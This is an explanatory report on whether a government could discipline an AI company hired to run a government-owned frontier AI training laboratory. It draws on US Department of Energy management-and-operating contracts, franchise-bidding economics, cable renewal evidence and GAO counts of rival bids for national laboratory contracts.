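# Government lock-in when only a few firms can run frontier AI training

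## How management contracts for government laboratories work

A government is locked in to a supplier when replacing it would cost so much that the supplier can perform worse, or ask for more, without losing the work. This old problem in public purchasing may take a new form in artificial intelligence, because only a handful of companies know how to train the most capable models. If a government wanted its own laboratory for that work, it could own the site and hire one of those companies to run it. Its main leverage over the company would then be the threat to hire another when the contract ended, and that threat is weak if no other company can do the job.

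Since the Second World War, the United States has owned laboratory sites and paid outside organisations to run them. Those at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, for example, began as part of the effort to build the atomic bomb. The organisation that runs a laboratory is called the operator. It can be a company, a university or a joint venture, and it often belongs to a parent company or university that has other business. The Department of Energy (DOE), which inherited the wartime laboratories, sets the research goals and controls security, safety and spending. The operator hires the scientists and decides from day to day how to do the work. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces the arrangement from the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, through which Congress continued it in peacetime.

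One reason the US government hires contractors to run laboratories, instead of employing the scientists itself, is that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not bind a contractor, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). The same reason would apply today to a government that wanted to attract AI researchers, who command very high salaries. Department of Energy officials also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, that these contracts take fewer federal staff to manage, according to *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016). But an agency with few people who understand the work is badly placed to judge the operator, let alone to find a better one.

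### The M&O contract and the FFRDC

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, has a special category for these arrangements, the management and operating (M&O) contract. Under an M&O contract, an outside organisation operates, maintains or supports a research, development, special production or testing site on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the site, which must wholly or mainly serve one or more of the agency's major programmes. The Department of Energy reimburses the operator's costs, and the relationship usually lasts many years.

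Subpart 17.6 of the FAR lists four features that identify a management contract. First, the work has to use government-owned or government-controlled facilities, for instance for national defence, to carry out the agency's mission, or because private enterprise cannot or will not use its own. AI companies are willing to build their own data centres, so the case for a public AI laboratory would have to rest on defence or the agency's mission. Second, the government has to keep a special, close relationship with the contractor and its staff in areas such as safety, security and cost control. Third, the contractor has to keep the work wholly, or at least substantially, separate from its other business. Fourth, the work is long-term and closely related to the agency's mission, and the agency needs to ensure continuity and specially protect the orderly transfer of staff and work if the contractor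 changes.

GAO counted 22 M&O contracts in fiscal year 2015, on which the government spent almost $19 billion, nearly three-quarters of the Department of Energy's spending that year. The department said it was the only agency that used them. Under *Subpart 217.6* of the Defense Department's purchasing rules, the FAR's provisions on M&O contracts do not apply to the Defense Department, and defence and NASA officials told GAO that their agencies had no legal authority to use such contracts. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, and Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Pentagon, therefore work under other kinds of contract. An AI laboratory under the Pentagon would also need another kind of contract, unless Congress changed the law.

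A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research body with a status that doesn't depend on the kind of contract that pays for it. An agency sponsors an FFRDC to meet a long-term research need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The Congressional Research Service counted 42 of them in 2021, 16 under the Department of Energy. The ten laboratories of the department's Office of Science are FFRDCs with management and operating (M&O) contracts, while Lincoln Laboratory is an FFRDC without one.

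An FFRDC gets unusual access to government data, staff and equipment. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and it may not use that access to compete with private firms. An industrial firm may run an FFRDC if the centre is autonomous or a separate unit within the firm. The parent company and its other subsidiaries may still compete for federal work outside the centre. This exemption matters little to a university, but an AI company that sells models to the same government would not take the job without it.

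The wording of these rules is changing. In 2025 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began posting shorter model texts for agencies to use before formal rulemaking. The Department of Energy's contracting offices have used the model text for M&O contracts instead of the codified text since 3 November 2025, under the department's *PF 2026-01 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 17* (2025). The *FAR Overhaul* version of Part 17 keeps the definition, the periodic review and the passage on replacing contractors, but it omits the list of four features, which was still in the codified regulation in March 2026. The Council published proposed permanent rules on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, with no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

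The four features still describe how these contracts work, but the officials who write them no longer have the full list to work from. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 35, which covers FFRDCs, keeps the separate operating unit and a duty to plan for an orderly end to the relationship, including who owns the capital assets. It omits the special protection for the transfer of staff, so an agency that wanted that protection for an AI laboratory would be wise to write it into the contract.

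### From award to rebid

The head of the agency must personally decide to use a management and operating (M&O) contract, since the regulation does not allow delegation. Before the award, contracting officers must take "extraordinary steps" to check the bidder's technical and managerial capacity and to deal with conflicts of interest. They must also secure broad rights for the government to take part in later technical and managerial decisions.

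The contract then runs for a base term, commonly five years, which options and award terms can extend without a new competition. The department can exercise an option at its own discretion, while the operator earns an award term by meeting performance criteria in the contract. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, for example, a company tied to the University of Chicago won a full competition in 2006 for a contract with a five-year base and 15 possible award terms. The last possible expiry date was 30 September 2026, twenty years after the competition.

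At least once every five years, the contracting officer must review the contract and consider whether changing operators might meaningfully improve performance or cost. The officer should weigh the current operator's record, how a change would affect safety, defence and the agency's programmes, and whether qualified competitors are likely to bid. A shortage of competitors, which gives the current operator its power, therefore also counts as a reason to keep that operator. Before extending an agreement with a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), the sponsor must also confirm that it still needs the centre and has considered other sources.

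When the terms run out, the department can extend the incumbent's contract without competing offers or hold a rebid, which official documents call a recompetition, in which both the incumbent and other organisations may bid. The DOE Office of Science describes a policy, set out in a December 2009 memo by Energy Secretary Steven Chu, of preferring full and open competition but allowing extensions case by case where the department finds good grounds. The decision goes up to the Secretary. The department has used both options and has received few rival bids.

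GAO reviewed the planning documents for the 22 contracts and found that for 16 of them, the department had considered only extending the contract or holding a competition for similar work. For the other six, it also considered wider alternatives, such as moving some activities into separate contracts. Splitting the work could make it easier for new companies to compete, because a company that could not run a whole AI laboratory might still be able to run its data centre.

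### The government's levers

The department has several ways to press an operator during the contract. It can pay a fee on top of reimbursed costs and reduce that fee for poor work. It can withhold award terms or let the contract lapse. It can also terminate the contract for convenience at any time without proving fault, as the government can with any federal contract. A less drastic option is to redirect the work. GAO found that the department could add or change requirements under these contracts quickly, sometimes within weeks.

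The department's leverage over an operator comes mostly from the possibility of a rebid. A fee cut costs the operator at most its fee, which a parent company with large revenues elsewhere may barely notice. Non-renewal and termination require a successor, because the site's mission continues after the operator leaves. The department could close the site instead, but the FFRDC rules provide for that only when the sponsor no longer needs the centre. An operator that doubts there is a successor will also doubt the threat of dismissal, and can bargain harder over everything else, from the fee to the staff it assigns.

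The passage on renewal in *Subpart 17.6* acknowledges that officials often have little power to bring in rival bidders or replace the incumbent because the work is so unusual. The new model text makes the same point in slightly different words. The passage was about weapons plants and physics laboratories, but an AI laboratory would start with the same difficulty and add another, which concerns where the knowledge is held.

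### What changes hands when the operator changes

If the department replaces an operator, the laboratory's ability to carry on depends on its facility, its staff and the parent company's know-how, and the change affects each differently.

When the operator changes, the facility stays because the government owns it. At an AI laboratory, that would include the building, the power supply and, most importantly, the computer chips. But an M&O contract can also cover a site that the government controls without owning. If the department rented its computing power from the operator's parent company, or from a cloud business with ties to it, the chips could leave with the operator.

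The new operator normally keeps most of the site's workforce too, and brings in its own senior managers. Staff are free to leave, though, and an AI company might not hire a separate workforce for the site. If it instead lent its own researchers for a year or two, many would presumably return to the parent company, where they would have shares and a job waiting.

Replacing the operator could be harder in frontier AI training because more of the know-how could belong to the parent company. The operators of the Office of Science laboratories are universities, the non-profit research organisation Battelle and companies formed to hold a particular contract. Much of the knowledge of how to run an accelerator or a reactor is held by staff and in records at the site, so the laboratory keeps its science when the parent leaves. A company that trains frontier models could bring training software, prepared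 data and existing models that it had developed elsewhere, and could draw on the advice of colleagues who work off site. Neither the M&O rules nor the FFRDC rules oblige the parent to leave any of this behind. Part 17 includes one related technique, "leader company contracting", in which the developer of a product passes proprietary know-how to other firms so that they can supply it too, but it reserves this for special circumstances.

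If the department strictly enforced the rule that the work must stay separate from the operator's other business, the laboratory would have to develop its own methods, and a new operator would inherit them. But the laboratory would get less of what made the company worth hiring. If the department relaxed the rule, the laboratory would probably do better work under the first operator and be harder to hand to a second.

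### Frontier training and the proposals so far

Frontier training means developing AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A developer trains a very large neural network on enormous amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips, and then trains it further on particular tasks and on people's judgements of its answers. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and the three are close to one another in capability. Meta and a few other American companies also train large models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba do too, but a US agency is very unlikely to hire them to run a secure site. There are therefore few plausible bidders, and some of them might not want the work.

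No AI company appears to run a government-owned laboratory for frontier training yet, and the best-known public proposals do not propose one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all mental work. It called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies but did not say who would own the result. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to the M&O system. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform and train AI models for science on it, but AI companies take part as partners, not operators. In Europe, Commission President Ursula von der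 Leyen announced public-private "gigafactories" for AI computing in February 2025 and compared them to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of states funds jointly.

If a government did hire an AI company as operator, would the prospect of a rebid discipline the company? One answer is that the threat would be empty because too few companies could do the work, the incumbent's know-how would be out of reach, and both sides would know this. Another is that the threat would still work because two or three serious rivals can be enough, the chips and much of the staff would stay, and AI companies soon learn what their rivals have learned. A third is that the government should rely on other tools instead of rebidding, such as contract terms that make the operator hand over what a successor would need, or a second source, meaning another supplier that the government keeps able to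 do the same work.

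## What economic theory says about rebidding a contract against the incumbent

The idea that rebidding can discipline a lone supplier owes most to the economist Harold Demsetz. His 1968 article *Why Regulate Utilities?* challenged the standard case for regulating services such as electricity, which one firm can supply to a town more cheaply than two. Economists had assumed that a lone supplier would charge monopoly prices unless the state regulated it. Demsetz replied that many firms can compete for the right to be that supplier, and that their bids can hold the price down even though only one of them does the work.

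Demsetz used the example of car licence plates. Suppose that a state makes drivers buy new plates every year and that one factory can make them all more cheaply than several could. If several qualified firms bid without colluding, and the state gives the yearly contract to the one offering the lowest price per plate, that price will be close to the cost of production. The state has to choose by price per plate, because a firm that won by paying the most for the contract would still charge drivers a monopoly price. Demsetz thought that the argument also held for services that need long-lasting equipment, since an outgoing firm could pass its equipment to the next one. He added that private firms already use long-term contracts to cope with an uncertain future.

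A government that hires a company to run a laboratory is in much the same position as the state that buys license plates. It needs one operator at a time, and several companies could bid for the first contract. Economists disagree about what happens when that contract ends.

### Why the second round differs from the first

Oliver Williamson replied to Demsetz in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) and expanded the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In this literature, a franchise is the exclusive right to supply a service. Williamson thought Demsetz had set aside the two things that matter most, durable equipment and uncertainty.

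A buyer would never need to rebid a contract that listed every future event and set a price for each. Nobody can write such a contract, so the buyer must choose between a long contract with gaps and a series of short ones.

Under a long contract, the two sides have to renegotiate whenever something unforeseen happens, and the supplier knows its own costs better than the buyer does. Reimbursing the supplier's costs keeps the price in line with them, but it gives the supplier less reason to save money and requires constant auditing. The Department of Energy's M&O contracts share this weakness. Williamson also thought that officials would rarely dismiss a supplier in mid-contract and would compromise instead, because dismissal looks like admitting they chose badly.

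Short contracts let the buyer adjust the terms at each renewal, and a supplier that expects a rebid soon has a reason to perform well. The legal scholar Richard Posner recommended short contracts for cable television. Their success depends on bidding parity, meaning that the incumbent has no advantage from having held the contract. Williamson gave two main reasons to doubt that parity would last beyond the first round of bidding.

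One problem was equipment. Posner had proposed that a new supplier could buy the incumbent's plant at its original cost less depreciation. Williamson pointed out that the incumbent could inflate the original cost, for example by buying from a company it owned, and that depreciation is hard to settle. The new supplier would offer only what the plant was worth in some other use, which for specialised equipment is very little. He expected the wide gap between the two figures to lead to long and expensive haggling.

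His other reason was what people learn on the job. Experienced workers learn the quirks of particular machines and find cheaper ways of running them. They also get used to working together and develop a shared shorthand. Replacing them all would be wasteful, so a new supplier has to hire them. But the staff have informal understandings with their current employer about promotion and job security, and they would want either a detailed contract or higher pay before trusting a new one. The incumbent can therefore keep them more cheaply than a rival can hire them.

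Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the change from a contest among many bidders in the first round to a bargain between the buyer and one supplier in the next. One objection is that the first bidders would foresee this and lower their opening bids until they had given up the future profits. Williamson answered that bidding below cost in the hope of later profits is risky, since the buyer may change the terms, and that prices set too low at first and too high later would be wasteful.

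Williamson's main example was Oakland, California, which in 1970 invited bids to build and run a cable television system. Crocker and Masten summarise the case in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (1996), a review of the evidence on such contracts. The city gave a 15-year contract to the company that offered the lowest monthly fee for basic service, and left the price of extra services for later agreement. The contract included damages for delay and a right to terminate. Choosing the winner by the basic fee encouraged misleading bids, and the city and the company later argued over price, quality and timing. Oakland had the right to take over the company's assets and pass them to another operator, but was either unable or unwilling to do so. Williamson acknowledged that Oakland had more trouble than most cities, and used the case to show how such contracts can fail rather than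 how often they do.

Government ownership removes much of the equipment problem. Williamson himself thought that rebidding could work for local airlines and perhaps for postal delivery, because the government can own the terminals and post offices, while planes and trucks are easy to sell second-hand. A publicly owned AI laboratory would fit that pattern if the government also owned the chips. Whether staff pose a problem depends on who employs them. At the national laboratories, most employees stay when the operator changes, so a rival doesn't have to hire them away from the incumbent. If an AI company staffed the site with its own researchers on loan, Williamson's argument would apply fully.

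Williamson added that the best arrangement can change as an industry matures. When the technology is less certain, contracts have more gaps, and buyers must rely more on supervision and less on competition. Frontier training is still relatively uncertain, with methods changing from year to year.

According to a study by the law professor George Priest that Crocker and Masten discuss, American cities in the nineteenth century signed franchise contracts, commonly for 20 to 30 years, with their gas, water and streetcar companies. When these caused trouble, the cities first wrote more detailed contracts and then turned to looser ones that left council committees or arbitrators to settle prices and standards over time. An M&O contract resembles those looser contracts because it gives the government broad rights to take part in later decisions.

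### When the buyer should favour the incumbent or the rival

In *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity* (1987), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analyze whether a government should try to equalize the bidding when it is unequal. In the first period of their two-period model, a buyer hires one firm, the incumbent, which can invest in ways that will lower costs later. In the second, the buyer either keeps the incumbent or replaces it with a rival. The buyer announces its rule for this choice at the start and sticks to it.

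The incumbent's cost in the first period is

C₁ = β − e₁ + i²/2

where β measures how inefficient the firm naturally is, e₁ is the effort it makes to cut costs, and i is its investment, which costs i²/2. In the second period the investment lowers the incumbent's cost by an amount ai, so that

C₂ = β − e₂ − ai

If the rival takes over, its cost is

C′ = β′ − e′ − kai

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the investment's benefit that passes to the rival. The investment is fully transferable when k = 1, like a well-documented data centre, and useful only to the incumbent when k = 0. Each firm knows its own efficiency and effort, but the buyer sees only the total cost and, in the main version, can't tell how much of it was investment.

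Under bidding parity, the rival takes over whenever it would be the cheaper firm at equal effort, which happens when β′ is less than β − (1 − k)ai. A stricter threshold favours the incumbent, and a looser one favours the rival. Laffont and Tirole found three effects that make the best rule differ from parity.

If an incumbent loses the contract, its successor benefits from any transferable investments the incumbent made. An incumbent that may be replaced therefore has little reason to make them, so the buyer should promise it a better chance of keeping the contract.

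Specific investment has the opposite effect. An efficient firm can pose as a less efficient one and put in less effort, so the buyer has to leave it some extra profit to prevent this. If the incumbent and the rival would have the same cost in the second period, even though only the incumbent benefits from the investment, the rival must be inherently more efficient. Few firms would be even more efficient than the rival, so the buyer can give it strong incentives without paying much extra profit. The rival is therefore cheaper to deal with, and the buyer should favor it.

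The remaining effect arises when a firm invests by learning on the job instead of spending money. A firm that slacks off to hide its efficiency also learns less, and it loses more from this if it expects to keep the contract. A better chance of renewal therefore makes slacking less attractive, which is another reason to favour the incumbent.

| What the incumbent invests | Can the buyer see it? | Does the benefit pass to the rival? | Whom should the buyer favour? |
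|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Fully | Neither |
| Money | Yes | Partly or not at all | The rival |
| Money | No | Fully | The incumbent |
| Money | No | Not at all | The rival |
| Learning on the job | No | Fully | The incumbent |
| Learning on the job | No | Partly | Either, depending on the numbers |

These results explain why Laffont and Tirole are pessimistic about a second source, meaning a rival that could replace the incumbent. Replacement makes most sense when the incumbent's investments are transferable, because the rival then starts with few handicaps. But if the buyer can't observe those investments, this is also when it should favour the incumbent, to encourage it to make them. In a special case that they solved in full, the bias should be largest for the least efficient incumbents, which are the most likely to lose the contract and so have the least reason to invest. In the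 journal version, Laffont and Tirole (1988) concluded that the gains from a second source "are not so large as one might hope".

For an AI laboratory, the transferable investments would include clean training data, well-documented software and a capable site workforce. A government would want all of these, but an operator that feared replacement would neglect them. The table also suggests a remedy. If officials can see what the operator is building, they can require these investments directly and then rebid the contract without favoring any bidder. That takes officials who understand the work, and an agency that chose an M&O contract to save on staff may have too few of them.

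Laffont and Tirole also found that the best way to pay the operator depends on the type of investment. If the buyer can't observe spending on investment, it should reimburse more of the costs in the first period and move closer to a fixed price in the second. If the investment is learning through effort, the buyer should do the reverse, at least in the simplest version of their model. M&O contracts reimburse costs throughout, which matches neither pattern. Laffont and Tirole proposed paying a replaced incumbent a cancellation fee, with a larger fee for a more efficient firm. They recognised that tying the incumbent's pay to its successor's performance could encourage transferable investment, but they did not do so, partly because the successor and the buyer could manipulate the accounts to make the old operator pay a penalty.

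The model leaves out much of what could make an AI operator hard to replace. It assumes that the two firms are equally likely to be efficient at the start and that only the first period creates differences between them. An AI company would arrive with years of private know-how, so it could have a large advantage even if it invested nothing at the site.

### Handicapping the incumbent

A buyer can also use a rebid to get a lower price from an incumbent it wants to keep. Suppose the incumbent can do a job for 100 and its nearest rival can do it for 120. In an ordinary auction, the incumbent will win with a bid just below 120. But if the buyer can convincingly threaten to hire the rival unless the price falls to 100, the incumbent will accept 100.

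Luton and McAfee (1986), in *Sequential Procurement Auctions*, studied a buyer that awards two similar projects, one after the other, without knowing the firms' costs. Each firm draws a random cost for the first project, then draws again before the second, which represents learning, and keeps the lower cost. They found that the buyer should handicap the winner of the first project when it awards the second. A rival with a new, lower cost need only beat the price that the buyer effectively paid the incumbent, even if the incumbent could do the work more cheaply. The incumbent can then keep the work only by finding a still cheaper method. The buyer sometimes ends up with the costlier firm, but it pays less on average because incumbents bid lower.

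Ontario Hydro, the Canadian province's electricity company, required an incumbent supplier to cut its cost by 15% to keep a contract, according to earlier work by McAfee and John McMillan.

This advice seems to contradict Laffont and Tirole's case for favouring incumbents whose investments are transferable. But learning in Luton and McAfee's model comes from luck, so a handicap can't discourage it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, learning takes money or effort, and a firm that expects a handicap will invest less. Much of an AI laboratory's progress would come from costly investment, so a handicap like Ontario Hydro's would be riskier there than for routine supplies.

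A handicap also works only if the supplier believes the buyer will apply it. Luton and McAfee thought governments could bind themselves by law more easily than private buyers. But the Department of Energy can already set aside its own preference for competition, and an operator that knows this has less reason to fear a handicap.

### The threat of losing the licence

For a frontier laboratory, quality is a larger worry for the buyer than cost, because the operator could assign its second-best researchers or keep its best ideas for its own products. Officials might well notice this but be unable to prove it in court.

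Neeman and Orosel (2004), in *Contestable Licensing*, were more hopeful about this problem than Williamson. In their model, a firm holds a licence and chooses each period whether to provide high or low quality. Low quality earns it more in the short run. Everyone can see the quality, but nobody can prove it to a court. At the end of each period a rival may offer money for the licence, and the holder may make a counter-offer. The higher offer wins. If the offers are equal, the regulator lets the holder keep the licence if its quality was high and otherwise gives it to the rival.

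The regulator must also set terms that make providing high quality forever worth more to the contract holder than providing low quality for one period and then being dismissed. At an interest rate of 5% a year, with a contest every year, this holds as long as low quality earns the holder less than 21 times as much per period as high quality. With a contest every five years, the limit falls to about 4.6 times.

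When both conditions hold, the holder provides high quality in every period and no rival ever challenges it. A rival would pay as much as the holder for the right to provide good service, so it could always take the licence from a holder that had let its standards slip. Researchers studying real contracts therefore can't tell from the number of rebids whether an unchallenged incumbent is taking advantage of lock-in or performing well because the threat of a rival bid works.

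Neeman and Orosel needed the strong assumptions that there are many firms, that all of them have the same technology, and that rivals judge an incumbent only by its conduct, not by which firm it is. They showed that without the last assumption, rivals might not challenge one particular firm, which could then provide poor service indefinitely. Such tacit tolerance is easier to imagine when there are only three or four possible bidders, which know one another well and compete in many other markets. Neeman and Orosel accepted that large sunk costs give the incumbent an edge. They suggested that the new supplier could pay for the old one's equipment, or that the state could own it, but conceded that in some industries the problem might be too severe for their scheme.

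The Department of Energy can dismiss a laboratory operator without proving fault, so it can act on what it sees without the tie-breaking rule. The condition that the operator must have something to lose is harder to meet, because a large parent company would hardly miss the fee. The government would have to make the contract worth keeping, through a larger fee or benefits such as early access to important work, before the threat of losing it could improve the operator's behaviour.

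### What happened when cable franchises came up for renewal

Economists' best test of rebidding comes from cable television, because thousands of American towns awarded franchises and later had to renew them. In the 1980s, local governments replaced the incumbent in only 7 of 3,516 renewal decisions, about one in 500, according to Mark Zupan's figures, cited by Neeman and Orosel. A 1984 law made it harder for towns to refuse renewal, so competition alone does not explain the figure.

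In *Cable Franchise Renewals* (1989), Zupan asked whether incumbent cable companies used their position to get better terms. As Crocker and Masten report, he compared 59 renewals with 66 new franchises that other towns awarded at about the same time. If incumbents were exploiting their towns, the renewals should have been clearly worse for the towns. Only two of the six contract terms he examined, the number of channels and the price of the main premium service, differed significantly. Zupan concluded that exploitation was not a serious problem. He credited penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power, the possibility that a city would run the system itself, and the companies' concern for their reputation.

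His other study, *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television* (1989), found that prices were lower where more companies had bid for the franchise, and that companies seldom broke their promises. Prager (1990), in *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets*, surveyed officials in 221 communities and reached a similar conclusion. Towns were more satisfied with companies that ran many cable systems, which had more to lose from a bad reputation. But more than a fifth of the communities reported problems such as serious disputes, late construction or poor service.

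Crocker and Masten objected that these studies judged franchising on its own, when the useful comparison was with how regulation would have performed in the same towns. The data could not show this because almost every town used franchises. A cable company that mistreated one town could also lose business in hundreds of others, and a town could compare its prices with its neighbours'. A government buying frontier AI would have only one laboratory, or perhaps two, and no neighbour's contract to compare with its own.

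London Underground's experience is also encouraging. It put a 30-year contract to run and renew its power network out to tender, and *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* found that competitive bidding was workable and beneficial, and that Oakland's problems did not arise. But a 30-year contract mostly postpones the question of what happens when the contract comes up for renewal.

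### An illustrative calculation

The arguments above suggest that an incumbent's power depends on how much the government would lose by replacing it. The simple formula below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that the incumbent could produce work worth v a year over a new contract of T years. A rival would produce r a year, but only after d years of lost output, and the change would cost S. If the incumbent withholds a share s of its value, the government gets (1 − s)vT by keeping it. If the government replaces it, it gets r(T − d) − S. The two are equal when

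s = 1 − [r(T − d) − S]/(vT)

Up to that share, the government is better off putting up with the incumbent than replacing it.

Suppose the incumbent can deliver v = $10 billion of value a year over a term of T = 5 years, or $50 billion in total. A rival can deliver r = $9 billion a year after a delay of d = 0.75 years, and switching costs S = $2 billion. The rival would deliver 9 × 4.25 = $38.25 billion, or $36.25 billion after the switching cost. The incumbent can therefore withhold up to 27.5% of its full value before the government would gain by replacing it. Of that, 10 percentage points come from the rival being less capable, 13.5 from the nine months of lost output and 4 from the switching cost.

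If the rival is instead just as good (r = 10) and the handover is quick and cheap (d = 0.1, S = 0.25), the share falls to 2.5%. The threat, weak in the first case, is now strong, although there is still only one rival.

At an AI laboratory, v would be the value of the models and research the operator produces at its best. The gap between v and r would depend on how far the next-best willing company lagged behind. Among the leading American companies, this gap could be small, provided at least one of the others wanted the contract.

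The lost time d would cover getting security clearances, learning how the computing cluster behaves, and rebuilding any software the incumbent took with it. If the incumbent also kept the latest model, its successor might have to train a new one. Slower work counts towards d too, so eighteen months at half speed is nine months lost. In the first example, each extra month lost adds 1.5 percentage points to the share that the incumbent can withhold.

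The switching cost S would include running the competition, paying two teams during the handover and settling any legal disputes. Contract terms that require the operator to prepare for its own replacement could reduce both S and d.

The length of the contract, T, matters because a successor has that long to make up for the disruption. With the first set of numbers, the share would be 18.75% for a ten-year contract and 53.75% for a two-year contract. Frequent rebids therefore give the government more chances to replace the incumbent but make each threat to do so weaker. Because AI moves so fast, losing nine months might also do more damage than the formula allows, if rival countries pulled ahead in that time.

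The result is an upper limit on how far the incumbent can take advantage of the government. An operator that doesn't know exactly how much the government will tolerate will probably stop short of that limit. A company that sells to many agencies may hold back further to protect its reputation, as the cable companies seem to have done. Politics usually has the opposite effect. Officials may fear being blamed for a failed handover, and an operator with allies in Congress can make replacement more painful than S reflects.

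The formula also assumes that the successor will deliver everything it can. If the government expects the new operator to withhold the same share as the old one, replacement is never worthwhile in either example, however large that share is. The threat of replacement therefore depends on a rival that has a reason to withhold less, such as firmer contract terms or the fear of being replaced itself.

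Finally, the formula assumes a single rival. With several, the government can choose the best and make them compete, which helps it keep more of r. More rivals don't shorten the handover, though, and some may not bid, because preparing an offer costs money and they may expect the incumbent to win. Even an open contest can draw a single bid, as one for Brookhaven National Laboratory did.

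## How often operators of US national laboratories face a rival bid

The Department of Energy and its predecessors have awarded and renewed laboratory contracts since the 1940s. Their records show how often an incumbent has had to beat a rival to keep its site, the pressure that Demsetz's argument relies on. Rivals usually bid for the department's weapons, nuclear and energy sites, but they have hardly ever bid for its science laboratories.

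### GAO's two counts

In 2016 GAO checked how the Department of Energy had last awarded each of the 22 management and operating (M&O) contracts in force at the end of fiscal year 2015. Five of those awards had involved no competition. One was to Stanford University, which had run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962 without ever facing a competition. The other four covered the Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia laboratories and a weapons-parts plant in Kansas City. The department had originally awarded these four through competition, as long ago as 1964 at Pacific Northwest, and had extended them when their terms ran out.

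The department had opened the remaining 17 contracts to competition, but seven of them received only one offer. Those seven cost $2.9 billion that year and the five contracts without competition cost $6.4 billion, together about half of all M&O spending. The White House budget office considers both practices high-risk.

A rate of about half is not unusual for the US government. GAO found that about 51% of the Defense Department's contract spending in fiscal year 2014 went to contracts that drew two or more offers. It warned that this figure might be too high, because the federal database can record an extension as competitive if the original award was competitive.

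M&O contracts stand out more for their length. On average, the 22 contracts ran for almost 13 years from the award to the end of the current term, and would run for 17 if the department used every option and award term. They ranged from about five years to almost 55, at SLAC. The department's other contracts for major sites averaged 7.4 years. Some laboratories outside the M&O system have also kept their operators for decades. NASA has extended the contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory without competition since 1958, and the Defense Department has done the same for Lincoln Laboratory since 1951.

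GAO's later review, *Additional Actions Could Further Strengthen Competition* (2023), examined the 15 competitions that led to Department of Energy contracts worth at least $750 million in fiscal years 2015 to 2020. The median competition drew three offers, which the department's officials generally consider sufficient. The median number of organisations bidding, alone or in a team, was three in the six competitions for M&O contracts and eight in the other nine.

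These figures cover only the contests the department chose to hold. In the same six years, its Office of Science extended six contracts that were large enough to have qualified. It had last opened three of them to competition between 2005 and 2009, and Oak Ridge's in 1999. It had not opened the Pacific Northwest or SLAC contracts to competition since first awarding them. The department reported that it awarded more than 90% of its contract dollars competitively from 2017 to 2021, but did not say how many offers it received.

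According to GAO's 2016 list of individual contracts, none of the ten Office of Science laboratories had faced a rival offer when its contract was last awarded. Three contracts had been awarded without a competition, and seven had drawn one offer. Of the other 12 contracts, which cover weapons, nuclear and energy sites, ten had drawn two to five offers each. The same department and regulation govern both groups, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference.

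### Why rivals stay away

Officials gave GAO several reasons for the shortage of bidders. Few organisations can do such technical and wide-ranging work. Some incumbents have held their contracts for decades, and potential bidders assume that an operator with a good record will win again. Some also own the laboratory's land, as Stanford does at SLAC and Iowa State University does at the Ames Laboratory. A new operator there would have to negotiate access and infrastructure with the institution it had replaced.

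Bidding is also expensive relative to the fees a winner can earn. Contractors regularly told the department that preparing an offer for an M&O contract cost them $3 million to $5 million, and the fees are lower than on other federal contracts. Some officials and one contractor's staff did not think this made the work unattractive, because the operator invests little of its own money and takes little risk.

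Operators' fees vary widely. A Blue Ribbon Commission appointed to advise the Secretary of Energy reported in *Competing the Management and Operations Contracts for DOE's National Laboratories* (2003) that the largest fee on offer was 1% of the budget or less at all but four laboratories. In 2001 the fee at Ames was $79,000, while one for-profit operator elsewhere earned $31.7 million. At the Ames rate, it would take 38 years of fees to recover the cost of a $3 million bid, though bidding for such a small laboratory would presumably cost less. Universities have other reasons to run a laboratory, such as prestige and access to its equipment, but these are worth most to a nearby university, which is often the incumbent.

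The Department of Energy has tried to attract more bidders by using award terms to offer longer contracts. Officials said longer terms also encourage an operator to invest in staff training. But every year added to a contract postpones the next rebid. Extensions also suit the department's small contracting staff. In its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, contract spending came to about $287 million per procurement employee, compared with $9 million in civilian agencies outside the department.

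Some companies doubt that a contest will be fair. GAO interviewed 24 organisations that had shown interest in the 15 large contests, and 15 of the organisations were concerned about how the department judged offers. Two thought that incumbents had an unfair advantage because they knew the site. GAO found no support for the complaints in the contract files. In three weapons contests, however, the official in charge departed from the advisers' scores, which may have changed the winner. GAO found the written explanations generally clear, but noted that companies can stay away because they believe a contest is unfair, even when they are mistaken.

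Most of these obstacles would matter less for a frontier AI laboratory. A few million dollars is trivial to a leading AI company, and no university would own the site. But the company would have to commit scarce researchers to a job that might pay it little, which could deter it from bidding, just as small fees deter engineering firms from bidding for physics laboratories.

The way the department scores bids could create a new obstacle for rivals. In four of the five weapons contests GAO reviewed, past performance was the most important criterion, and officials said they gave priority to earlier work for the department. The FAR bars officials from marking a bidder up or down for having no relevant record. But after one term at an AI laboratory, the incumbent would be the only company with a record of running one for the government.

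### The rules on competing and extending

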